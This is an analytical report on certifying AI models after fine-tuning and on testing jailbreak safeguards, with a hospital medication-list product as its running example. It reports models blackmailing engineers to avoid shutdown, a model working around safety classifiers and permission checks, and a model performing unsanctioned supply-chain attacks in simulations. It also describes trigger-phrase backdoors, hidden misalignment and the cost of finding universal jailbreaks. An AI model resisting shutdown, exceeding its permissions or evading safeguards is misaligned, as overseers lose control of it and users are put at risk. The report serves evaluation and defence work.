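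Other experiments also suggest that misalignment caused by different fine-tuning tasks relies on some of the same components. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned three copies of a 3-billion-weight Qwen model, one each on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations. They ranked 368 attention heads by their contribution to the misalignment, and three heads were in the top five for all three models. They then replaced the outputs of each model's top five heads with those from the original model. In a test with only nine prompts, this reduced the share of misaligned answers from 38.9% to 22.9% in the medical model, from 50.7% to 12.5% in the financial model and from 41.7% to 11.1% in the sports model.

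Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* that fine-tuning can change a model's "character", meaning its stable behavioural tendencies. Models they fine-tuned on answers written in an evil character became much more misaligned than models they fine-tuned on incorrect advice, which is not very surprising because the evil-character answers were openly malicious. But the evil-character models scored almost the same as before on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, so an examiner who repeated only capability tests would have seen almost no change.

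The inference account does not easily explain a result from Zhang and colleagues. They fine-tuned models on chemistry answers that people had posted online, using either the most upvoted or the most downvoted answer to each question. The downvoted answers caused more misalignment, as the account predicts, but the upvoted ones also caused some, even though good answers should not suggest a bad author. Nadaf likewise found that most of the movement towards misaligned answers occurred under any fine-tuning, including on harmless data. The most plausible interpretation is that harmful data affects a shared structure and that fine-tuning also causes a more general drift, which nobody has fully explained.

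### Two models with the same score

Most studies of emergent misalignment ask a model a few open-ended questions and report one number, the share of its answers that another model judges misaligned. Domingues and colleagues developed EMERGE, a benchmark published in November 2026, to find out what that number doesn't show. It measures eight behaviours separately, using 3,202 test items. For each fine-tuned model, it leaves out items on the subject of the training data, so that it measures only behaviour that has spread beyond that subject.

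The benchmark compares the rate of a behaviour before fine-tuning, *r*, with the rate afterwards, *r*′:

shift = (*r*′ − *r*) / (1 − *r*)

The shift is the share of the possible increase that occurred. If a model gave deceptive answers 60% of the time before fine-tuning and 77% afterwards, the shift would be 0.17/0.40, or 0.425. A shift of 0 means no change, and 1 means the model now always shows the behaviour.

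The team fine-tuned eight open-weight models on each of 13 datasets known to cause misalignment. The table shows average shifts for six of the models.

| Model | All eight behaviours | Deception | Hallucination | Dangerous content | Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.18 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
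| Gemma-3-4B | 0.22 | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.08 | 0.43 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Gemma-4-31B looks almost unaffected on average, but its deception score rose considerably. Models already gave deceptive answers to 46% to 70% of the deception items before fine-tuning, so Gemma's shift of 0.43 on them corresponds to an increase of roughly 13 to 23 percentage points.

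Qwen3.8-27B barely changed, but this may not mean it is robust. The team fine-tuned every model by adding small adapters, and in this one the adapters reached the attention modules in only 16 of its 64 layers. Another fine-tuning method might have changed it more.

Domingues and colleagues also gave all 104 fine-tuned models the eight questions used in most earlier work. The share of misaligned answers predicted the overall shift reasonably well, with a rank correlation of 0.84, but poorly predicted which behaviours had changed. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on the eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. On average across the eight models, fine-tuning on insecure code led to a score of 0.00 on those questions but a shift of 0.18 in discrimination. Fine-tuning on bad mathematics answers also led to a score of 0.00, but a shift of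 0.31 in deception.

The hospital might care much more about invented drugs than about opinions on world domination, so it needs a separate score for each behaviour. Even separate scores can mislead. Ministral-3-14B lost nearly seven points on capability tests, so some of the answers counted as hallucinations may reflect lost knowledge. The team also trained each combination of model and dataset only once, and used other models to judge the answers.

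### Medical fine-tuning with good intentions

Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. This is a more common risk than training on deliberately bad advice, which few integrators would do. Qi and colleagues found the effect in 2023 after fine-tuning on ordinary instructions and answers, and others later found it after fine-tuning on primary-school mathematics.

Results in medicine are mixed. *JMedEthicBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would refuse unethical medical requests in Japanese, using 2,345 conversations based on 67 guidelines from the Japan Medical Association. Each conversation became gradually more harmful over three turns, and two other models scored every reply from 1 (most harmful) to 10 (safest). Two medical models fine-tuned from Qwen3 models had lower average scores than their originals, 4.50 compared with 5.60 for the model with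 8 billion weights and 4.85 compared with 6.40 for the one with 32 billion.

Across all 22 models in the study, the median score fell from about 9.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the third. A re-test using only single questions would have missed much of the problem.

Shen, Wu and Yu (June 2026) examined judgement as well as refusals in *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy*. They gave models the same cases with and without a complication, such as irrelevant detail or a patient whose account contradicted the laboratory results. In one case, the patient denied drinking although blood tests indicated liver damage from alcohol. When cases contained such contradictions, Qwen3-8B abandoned 27% of its correct judgements and a medically fine-tuned version abandoned 50%. Changing details such as the patient's gender or age left the judgement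 unchanged in 85% of cases for Qwen3-8B and 67.5% for the fine-tuned version.

These are large differences from small samples. The original model reversed 9 of its 33 initially correct judgements, and the fine-tuned model reversed 14 of 28. The original treated 6 of 40 pairs unequally, and the fine-tuned model 13. On a simple statistical test, chance alone would produce a gap as big as either of these about one time in nine. On the clean versions of the contradiction cases, the original was right on 33 of 40 and the fine-tuned model on 28. These counts suggest that the clean cases gave a small warning, although Shen and colleagues say they gave none.

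The broadest comparison found no consistent harm from medical fine-tuning. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (April 2026), Nakao and Takemoto gave each model 270 harmful instructions for directing a simulated robot in a patient's room, such as giving one patient the medication labelled for another. Seven of the 14 medical models violated medical ethics less often than their general-purpose counterparts. On average, the medical models' violation rate was 3.4 percentage points lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

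Results differed between model families. The UltraMedical models were safer than their originals, whereas Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and the Aloe models were less safe. MedGemma was less safe with 4 billion weights and safer with 27 billion, the opposite of Liu and colleagues' study, where the larger model lost more. Knowing that a model was fine-tuned for medicine therefore gives an examiner very little information about whether it has become more or less safe, so the examiner has to test that particular model.

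The hospital's error rate is even harder to infer from these studies. Shen and colleagues' test of extracting facts from cluttered text is the closest to the hospital's task, and the fine-tuned model did worse on it. But each of their tests used only 40 cases. If fine-tuning raised the rate of dangerous errors from one in 1,000 to ten in 1,000, a 40-case test would have only a 33% chance of catching even one.

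### The same recipe can give different results

In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues at the National Research Council Canada (2025) tested how repeatable a fine-tuning procedure is, which matters to an integrator who hopes to certify a procedure once and then reuse it. They fine-tuned a small Llama model and a small Mistral model on general questions and answers, after removing all safety-related questions. They ran each fine-tuning five times with the same data and settings but a different random seed, the number that sets chance elements of training such as the order of examples. They then gave each model 440 unsafe requests and counted how many it fulfilled.

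Fine-tuning substantially increased the models' compliance with unsafe requests in every case, but the size of the increase varied. In the most extreme case, the model fulfilled 73% of unsafe requests with one random seed and 82% with another. Results also varied when the team tested the same model repeatedly, and they varied more after fine-tuning than before. A supplier could train five versions and submit the one that scores best, so a certificate should identify the final weights and not just the training procedure.

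Fraser and colleagues also had the Llama model answer the training questions, then fine-tuned it on its own answers. This did much less damage than training on answers written by people, even though the procedure was the same. They conclude that the damage comes mainly from the content or format of new data. Earlier research they cite, by He and colleagues, found that among harmless examples, those containing lists, bullet points or mathematical formats did the most harm to safety, and the hospital's training data would consist almost entirely of lists.

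*Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models* (Paramkusham, 2026) reports 216 runs with three models of 1 to 2.6 billion weights, covering healthcare, law and finance. Gemma-2's score on a test of common misconceptions fell by about six percentage points after training on healthcare or finance data, while Llama 3.2's rose by about two after training on law or finance data. The two safety-trained models fulfilled a larger share of harmful requests, but the average increase was only 3.3 percentage points.

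Efforts to protect safety didn't help and sometimes made models less safe. One method, mixing examples of good answers into the training data, raised the share of harmful requests fulfilled by 9.6 percentage points on average and by up to 45 in individual cases. Paramkusham also found that one model's apparent safety collapse was a scoring error. The scoring program recognised refusals by phrases such as "I'm sorry, but" and missed those written with a curly apostrophe.

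The damage can be repaired afterwards, but the repair also changes the model's weights. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that takes the pattern of internal activity associated with refusal in the original model and strengthens it in the fine-tuned one. A simplified version, tested on a medical Llama 2 model, reduced the success rate of one automated jailbreak from 31% to 4%, but the success rate of another attack rose from 1.4% to 2.8%.

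Nadaf's attempts to edit out misalignment after training were less successful. After one edit, about 97% of the structure he had tried to remove was present again in the supposedly cleared part of the model. Adding the same amount of activity as before still brought the misalignment back. A supplier's claim to have found and deleted the problem is therefore weak evidence unless someone has tried and failed to bring the behaviour back.

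### Good behaviour may not spread

With safety training, the worry is instead that the effects may stay too narrow. Anthropic studied this after finding in 2025 that models from several companies sometimes misbehaved in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing engineers to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared ways of training this behaviour out of Anthropic's Claude models.

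Training Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like those in the test reduced blackmail almost to zero. But the model still misbehaved in situations unlike the training scenarios, much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models did. An examiner who used the developer's own test would have seen an excellent score but learned little about the model's behaviour in other situations.

Other training had wider effects. In one dataset, the user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives thoughtful advice. The technical blog ice-ice-bear (2026), which summarises the work, reports that three million tokens of this data improved the test score as much as about 85 million tokens of scenarios resembling the test. Training on the advice data also gave better results on a separate assessment. Anthropic hypothesises that this data teaches ethical reasoning as well as correct answers, according to passages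 quoted on the link blog skybrian. Training on documents about the principles Claude should follow, combined with stories about well-behaved AI, reduced misbehaviour by more than a factor of three, even though this material was unrelated to the test.

Training on insecure code can make a model broadly misaligned, while training on good conduct may work only in situations like the training scenarios. This may be partly because of what is easiest to learn. Soligo and colleagues (2026), cited by Zhang and colleagues, found that models learn broad misalignment more easily than misalignment confined to one subject. When the training scenarios all look alike, however, the easiest lesson may be to behave well in scenarios of that kind. There are exceptions on both sides, since insecure code had little effect on several of the models in EMERGE, and the effects of the advice data did spread.

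For the hospital, this means an improvement needs testing as widely as a fault. Suppose a pharmacist finds that the model guesses when an insulin dose is unclear, and the integrator fine-tunes it to mark such doses as unknown. The model may still guess unclear warfarin doses, or unclear insulin doses in letters with a different layout.

### When to void a certificate and what to test again

For model weights, the evidence on fine-tuning favours the FAA's rule, under which any change ends acceptance, over Brundage and colleagues' proposal to act only on material changes. A different random seed or a change in how the data is framed can alter behaviour, and nobody can yet tell whether a change matters by looking at the change alone. The old certificate can remain valid for the old weights, so the hospital could keep using them while an examiner tests the new version.

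| Change | Effect on the certificate | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning of the weights the product uses, for any purpose | Does not cover the new version | Repeat the task test and the safety tests |
| A safety repair or an attempt to remove knowledge | Does not cover the new version | Repeat the same tests, and check for refusals of harmless requests |
| The same fine-tuning run again with a new random seed | Does not cover the new version | Repeat the same tests on the weights that will be used |
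| A new adapter for another customer, which the hospital's product never loads | None, if the hospital's own files are unchanged | Confirm that the files and settings are identical |
| A new prompt or sampling setting with the same weights | Does not cover the new configuration | Repeat the tests with the new configuration |
| A new judge or scoring rule | None on the model, but old and new scores are no longer comparable | Score the old answers again |

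Prompts belong in the table because even a well-meant sentence can make a product unusable. Nakao and Takemoto extended the instructions for some of the least safe models with a reminder to behave responsibly. With the reminder, the smaller MedGemma refused 96.3% of harmless instructions, up from 7.0%.

After the model's weights change, the examiner should check the hospital's main claim with a fresh 2,995-letter test. The test should include difficult letters, such as ones with contradictions or a lot of irrelevant detail, and the examiner should report those results separately. If the certificate also includes a "will not" claim, the examiner should test refusals over several turns of conversation, measure different kinds of misbehaviour separately and check that the model still accepts harmless requests. Comparing the old and new versions is fairer if both answer the same questions and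 the same judge scores them. People should also read a sample of the answers, since doing so could have caught the apostrophe error.

Some misbehaviour appears only in particular circumstances. Su and colleagues trained models on 500 harmful examples that began with a trigger phrase and 500 harmless ones without it. The models behaved almost normally until the trigger appeared. Dubiński and colleagues (2026), cited by Domingues and colleagues, found that some methods of reducing emergent misalignment merely hide it, so that a model passes standard tests but misbehaves when the context resembles its training. A re-test should therefore include prompts that resemble the fine-tuning data, although no finite test can rule out every trigger. The examiner needs to see that data to write these prompts.

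### Whether a cheap check can replace the re-test

A reliable early warning would save much of this work, and researchers have several candidates. The simplest is the set of eight questions from earlier studies. A bad score is a good reason to reject a fine-tuned model at once, but a good score is much less informative. In EMERGE, fine-tuning on insecure code produced a score of zero on those questions but still changed other behaviour.

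Recording the loss on the fine-tuning data takes no extra work. Zhang and colleagues found that emergent misalignment usually grew as this loss fell, so models that had learned the harmful task better also tended to be more misaligned elsewhere. They tried several learning-rate schedules, but none produced a model that learned the task equally well with much less misalignment. Their results don't identify a safe threshold for the loss, and they come mostly from fine-tuning on harmful data.

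Zhang and colleagues also used the model's internal activity before fine-tuning to predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. The predictions explained 20% to 50% of the variation between questions. But fitting the predictor requires scores measured after fine-tuning, so the examiner would still need to test the new model. The method might help examiners choose which questions to ask first.

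Before training begins, Nadaf's first-update measure estimates how much the first weight update would shift the model's preference towards a misaligned answer on each question. These estimates correlated at 0.77 to 0.80 with the shifts that training later produced. However, most of that accuracy came from identifying questions on which any fine-tuning would change the answers, whether or not the data was harmful. The calculation also requires access to the weights and the training data, which a hospital that rents a model usually lacks.

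None of these checks has been shown to predict errors on a task like reading medication lists. A supplier could use them to discard poor candidates before paying pharmacists to mark thousands of letters, but the version it chose would still have to pass the full test.

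## Whether a safeguard failure stays within one capability

The hospital group may want a certificate for what its product will not do, as well as one for reading medication lists. A staff member with a login could ask the underlying model for help with a biological weapon, and a capable general-purpose model may be able to give useful help. A promise that the product won't do this is a "will not" claim, which a jailbreak can refute. If the certificate covers only biology, the examiner must also decide whether a jailbreak found in another subject, or on another model, counts against it.

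### Three ways a jailbreak can carry over

A jailbreak that works on one dangerous biology request may work on others. A certificate that the model never answers such requests is false if a jailbreak works even once. A more realistic certificate would allow isolated failures, because building a weapon takes many correct answers, but would rule out any technique that works on most dangerous biology requests. A jailbreak that carries over from one request to most others would invalidate this certificate too.

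A jailbreak may also carry over between subjects. If one developed for computer security also works on biology, the biology certificate fails. If it works only on computer security, the biology certificate stands, although the product may still be dangerous.

Finally, a jailbreak may carry over between models. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, compared 20 open-weight models and found that jailbreaks carried over more reliably between models with similar internal representations. A certificate could therefore fail because of a jailbreak developed on a model that the examiner never tested.

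Tests that use only techniques developed for biology on this one model can reveal carry-over between requests, but they will miss carry-over from other subjects and other models. The examiner also has to collect techniques that worked there and try them on biology requests.

Test reports often call attacks "universal", but the word has no fixed meaning here. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) from the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests leading models, uses it for attacks that work across a range of malicious requests to one model. The institute's web summary refers to a range of request categories, which suggests that these attacks carry over between subjects. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, counts an attack as universal if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one domain.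 A technique that worked on 70% of dangerous biology requests would not count under that definition, but it would refute almost any claim that the product "will not" help with them.

### Strong in one subject, weak in another

By December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. For biological misuse, its experts needed 10 minutes to break one system and more than seven hours to break another released six months later. Safeguards improved much less outside biology. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by one of the institute's researchers, put the time needed for a jailbreak at five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content.

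That difference suggests that some failures stay within one subject. The institute reports that the difference between subjects exists within a single model. If the quick technique had also worked on biology, the experts would not have needed hours to find one that did.

The institute gives two reasons for the unevenness. Developers may build a monitor for only one subject, which leaves other subjects much more exposed. Subjects with few harmless uses are also easier to defend, because blocking them affects ordinary users less. Models' general ability matters little, since their scores on a standard science test accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well they resisted attacks. The institute concludes that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort a developer puts into them.

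Protection was uneven even within a subject, and some systems answered certain malicious requests without a jailbreak. An examiner who drew test requests from only one area of biology could miss these gaps.

FAR.AI's July 2026 results include a safeguard failure that extended across several subjects. The team ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models to estimate the cost of finding a universal jailbreak. For Grok 4.5, $58 bought an attack that extracted harmful information in every domain tested, including chemistry, biology and computer security. Finding an attack that worked for computer security alone cost $24. The universal attack would have invalidated a certificate for biology or any other subject tested. Finding a universal jailbreak for Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that finding one this way would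 cost more than $14,000. It adds that this is "not a certificate of safety", since it tested only a selection of attacks and assumed an attacker who makes little effort.

More recent scores also differ by subject. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, run by the AI testing company Gray Swan, reports the chance that a single attempt breaks a model's safeguards. For GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, the chance was 1.4% for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological weapons. For Gemini 4 Neon, it was 5.7% and 6.2%. These rates are low for a single attempt, but if attempts were independent, 24 attempts at 2.9% would give about an even chance of at least one success.

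### Refusals and separate classifiers

A developer can train a model to refuse harmful requests or put a separate barrier around the model, and the choice affects what an examiner can certify. Trained refusals share weights with everything else the model does, and pruning experiments by Orgad and colleagues suggest that different kinds of harmful answers share a mechanism. An examiner therefore cannot test the model's refusal of harmful biology requests separately from the rest of the model.

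A safety classifier is a smaller AI system that checks the main model's inputs, outputs, or both. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Anthropic uses such classifiers for computer security. When one detects a potentially harmful request or answer, it blocks the main model's response, and a less capable model handles the request instead. Anthropic uses another classifier for biology.

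Because a classifier has its own weights, inputs and outputs, an examiner can run it on thousands of labelled requests and count the dangerous ones it misses and the harmless ones it blocks. Changing the classifier for one subject also does not change the main model's weights. In August 2026, for example, Anthropic rewrote the rules for its biology classifier, retrained it on new data and checked that it still triggered on harmful and dual-use research. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), this reduced biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85%. That change alone would not have required a new test of the computer security classifier.

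Testers can also switch a classifier off to find out how much of the protection comes from it. The UK AI Security Institute did this with OpenAI's classifiers for computer security, as described in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). Anthropic releases the same weights as Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which differ only in their safeguards, according to their *System Card* (2026). Fable is open to everyone, while Mythos relaxes the safeguards on particular subjects for vetted customers. The *System Card* also reports that the model's own handling of single harmful requests was somewhat worse than that of recent Claude models, although Anthropic had found no critical jailbreak of Fable 5.1's safeguards for computer security. One layer can therefore weaken while another holds, so an examiner needs to test both.

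Another advantage of classifiers is that their scope can be written down. Anthropic has published a list of what its computer security classifiers for Fable 5 should block, such as writing malware, and what they should allow, such as debugging. Fraud without malware and breaking website captchas are outside their scope. Separate classifiers block some of these activities, and Anthropic does not consider others harmful. An examiner could check the classifiers against this list, much as an aviation examiner checks a component against its specification.

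Early evidence for this kind of barrier is encouraging. SC Media reports that Anthropic's automated attacks on Fable 5, using mostly simple computer security tasks, succeeded 5.4% of the time, compared with 56.6% for the older Claude Opus 4.8. About 100,000 attempts in a public bug bounty, which pays people for finding flaws, produced two jailbreaks that worked on specific tasks but no universal one. These figures come from the developer, but FAR.AI's separate test of the same model also found no universal jailbreak.

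### What a classifier certificate would assume

Testing a classifier on its own does not show that the whole product is safe. As in aviation's assume-guarantee reasoning, the certificate would need written assumptions about everything around the classifier, and someone would have to check each one.

The most basic assumption behind a certificate that relies on a classifier is that every request and answer passes through the classifier. Anyone who has the model's weights can run the model without it, so the certificate depends on the developer keeping the weights secret. Customers with special access may also use the model without some safeguards. For example, a certificate for Fable 5.1 would not cover Mythos 5.1, even though their weights are identical.

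A safeguard classifier must be able to interpret whatever the main model can. The UK AI Security Institute warns that a more capable model may be easier to attack if its defences have not improved as well. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5. Because the classifiers are the same, earlier test results on ordinary requests should still apply to Fable 5.1, but results on hostile requests may not, because the newer model might be able to interpret a disguised request that the classifiers miss.

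The model itself may try to get around the barrier, though an examiner would normally expect this only from users. While monitoring its staff's use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found that in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs, the model worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks to finish a user's task. Aviation requires partitioning to hold even when the component inside it misbehaves, so an examiner should test directly whether the barrier holds when the model tries to get around it.

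If a classifier sends blocked requests to a weaker model, the certificate also has to cover that model. This can make the certificate's claim easier to support, because when the classifier works, the user gets no more help than the weaker model can give, and an examiner can measure how much that is. For example, Anthropic says Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on computer security tasks because its classifiers send those tasks to Opus 4.8.

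Finally, someone has to decide where one subject ends and another begins. A question about a toxin could count as chemistry or biology, and both classifiers might miss it because each was built to leave such questions to the other. The boundaries can also change between model versions. Anthropic wanted Fable 5's classifiers to block searches for software flaws that other widely available models could not find, whereas Fable 5.1 lets all users look for flaws in source code. A certificate that mentioned only "the cyber safeguards" would therefore have meant something different for each version.

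Even if all these assumptions are true, the evidence is weaker than VALID's mathematical limit, which applies to every prompt. A safety classifier is a trained model, and nobody has proved that it will catch every dangerous request.

### Effects on the hospital's own task

A safeguard can also fail by blocking something harmless. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked because it considered the model's ability in that subject dangerous. If the hospital's product had run on Fable 5 with the same classifiers, a letter about a serious infection might have triggered the switch to a weaker model, and the hospital's test would then have measured a mixture of two models.

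After the August update, more of those letters would have gone to Fable 5, so accuracy on medication lists could have changed even though neither model's weights had. The examiner should therefore list the classifiers and the backup model in the certificate, record which model produced each list, and repeat the test when a classifier update changes the share of lists each model produces.

A problem in one subject can also cut off access to the entire model. On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5's release, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after learning that researchers at Amazon could get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic could not check users' nationalities in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Some US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after government approval on 26 June, but Fable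 5 stayed unavailable until 1 July. According to Anthropic, weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and the technique exposed none of the stronger abilities that the safeguards were meant to restrict. A hospital that relied on Fable 5 to produce medication lists would still have lost that service for almost three weeks. A certificate for one capability cannot prevent this, so the hospital needs another way to produce the lists.

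### Attackers learn

One objection to certifying safeguards is that attackers adapt their jailbreak attempts to defeat the model, which does not happen with discharge letters. Attackers learn from their failures and share their successes, so the 100,000 attempts in the bug bounty cannot be treated as a random sample of all future attempts. Finding no universal jailbreak among them therefore does not show that the chance of one is below about three in 100,000 per attempt, as it would if the sample were random.

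Measured costs can also become outdated quickly. Finding a jailbreak may cost more than $14,000, but once someone publishes it, others can use it for almost nothing. Anthropic says it is "probably impossible" to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks.

The objection rules out a permanent "will not" certificate. A dated certificate could still record that testers found no jailbreak that worked on more than a stated share of requests in this subject, on this version of the product, and list the testers' skills and the hours they spent. That record would stay true, but its usefulness would depend on how quickly the developer learns of new attacks and responds to them, so the certificate should also set a deadline for repairs and an expiry date.

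The June episode shows that a safeguard can be repaired quickly. Within 18 days of the export order, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found them extremely strong. However, the 99% figure applies to one known technique and gives little information about how well the classifier would block the next one. The new classifier also blocked harmless coding requests more often, so an examiner should count false alarms again after each repair.

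Few developers have made commitments that would support such a certificate. Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, reports in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that only two frontier developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, have a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Gleave adds that developers set their own timetables for updating safeguards and do not guarantee they will act on a report.

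The parties also need to agree on which jailbreaks are serious enough to justify suspending a certificate. Anthropic has drafted a 0-to-4 scale for rating computer security jailbreaks. The rating depends on how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easy it is to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to find. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a similar rating system in November 2026.

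Under Anthropic's draft, the same jailbreak can receive a lower rating over time. One that revealed the Log4Shell software flaw in 2021, before anyone else could find it, would have received a high rating. Today it would receive a zero, because every scanner detects that flaw. Rating jailbreaks this way makes sense for deciding how urgently to respond, but a zero does not mean that the safeguard worked. A certificate should therefore specify whether it certifies that the product will not give a certain kind of help, or only that it will not give help that is unavailable elsewhere.

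None of these arrangements works well for open-weight models. The UK AI Security Institute notes that people can cheaply remove such a model's trained refusals and disable its classifiers, and that the developer cannot patch copies it does not host. An examiner could still certify a hospital's installation of an open-weight model, with its filters and access controls, but the certificate would not apply to anyone else's copy.

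## How developers, regulators and auditors scope their claims now

Developers of frontier models publish claims about single subjects, such as biology or computer security. Regulators authorise medical devices for single uses, and auditors mostly examine whole products or whole companies. All of them have had to decide what a claim describes, how long it lasts and which changes end it. Their choices are evidence of how narrow a claim people are willing to sign.

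### Ratings by subject

Several large developers have a safety framework, a policy that lists dangerous subjects and a level of ability in each that would call for stronger protection. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks three subjects: biological and chemical weapons, computer security, and AI's ability to improve itself. For each subject, a model can reach "High", which requires safeguards before release, or "Critical", which requires them during development as well. The same model can have different ratings in different subjects.

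OpenAI rates a model's computer security capability Critical if, without human help, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a high-level goal. OpenAI rated its GPT-5.6 Sol model High. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, it announced that early results were too strong to rule out a Critical rating.

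Under that wording, the developer treats the model as if it might have the capability unless someone can show that it doesn't.

A rating is still not a certificate, because the company writes the threshold, runs many of the tests and makes the decision. Brundage and colleagues compare this to companies checking their own homework. They add that companies and outside evaluators usually don't publish the details of the threats they have in mind, so readers cannot judge whether a threshold is set at the right level. The Astra episode counts in the frameworks' favour, since OpenAI raised its own product's rating and outside tests later supported the higher rating.

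### How developers argue that a model cannot do something

A developer that wants to keep a model below a threshold needs an inability argument, which usually has four parts:

1. The threshold describes the harmful ability precisely enough that a tester could recognise it.
2. Proxy tests, which should be easier than the real harm, stand in for it.
3. Elicitation brings out the most the model can do on those tests.
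4. A margin separates the model's best result from the threshold. It allows for whatever the testers missed and for improvement before the next test.

The choice of proxy can determine the outcome. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for computer security, compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. One of its test suites, FrontierCyber, measures whether models can find unknown flaws in real software and hardware.

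| FrontierCyber difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

An inability argument has to show that the model meets neither of OpenAI's two conditions, since either one is enough. Neither model solved any of FrontierCyber's Elite challenges (bottom row), but FrontierCyber mainly tests finding flaws. On a separate Irregular suite that tests whole attacks, including planning and recovery from mistakes, average success rose from 27% to 59%.

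Weak elicitation can also produce a reassuringly low estimate of a model's capability. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), estimates the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. AISI limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens so that it could compare models over several years. Without the limit, the newest models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate a length. The limit makes sense for tracking a trend, but the resulting figure would be poor support for a claim about the most a model can do.

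The same work gives a rough idea of how long a margin lasts. If a model can handle tasks of length *h*, the threshold lies at length *H*, and the achievable length doubles every *T* months, the time left is

*T* · log₂(*H*/*h*)

If a model handles one-hour tasks and the threshold is eight hours, the margin is three doublings. In November 2025, AISI estimated that task length doubled every 8 months, so the margin would last two years. By February 2026, it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, which would shorten the margin to 14 months.

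Two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, beat both trends. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, completed 16-minute tasks at 80% reliability. Reaching eight hours from there would take nearly five doublings, or almost two years on the faster trend. Mythos Preview, announced a little over six months after Sonnet 4.5's release, completed all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. Six tasks are too few for a precise estimate, but a developer that had relied on the trend would have badly overestimated its margin.

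### From April to December 2026

AISI also tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to break into over many steps. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a company network that AISI expects would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, but it could not complete another range, "Cooling Tower", which includes industrial control equipment.

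Later in the year, AISI tested a newer version of the same model and built harder ranges. The latest range, Zero Energy, has stronger security, and its designers planted no route for the model to find, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

| Range | Model | Attempts solved |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
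| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, April version | None |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that ran to the end |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the range had taken five months to build, with help from the security firm SpecterOps, and that AISI's chief executive said he had expected it to last much longer. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per solution, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Twelve successes in 12 runs imply, with 95% confidence, a true success rate of at least 78% under the same conditions.

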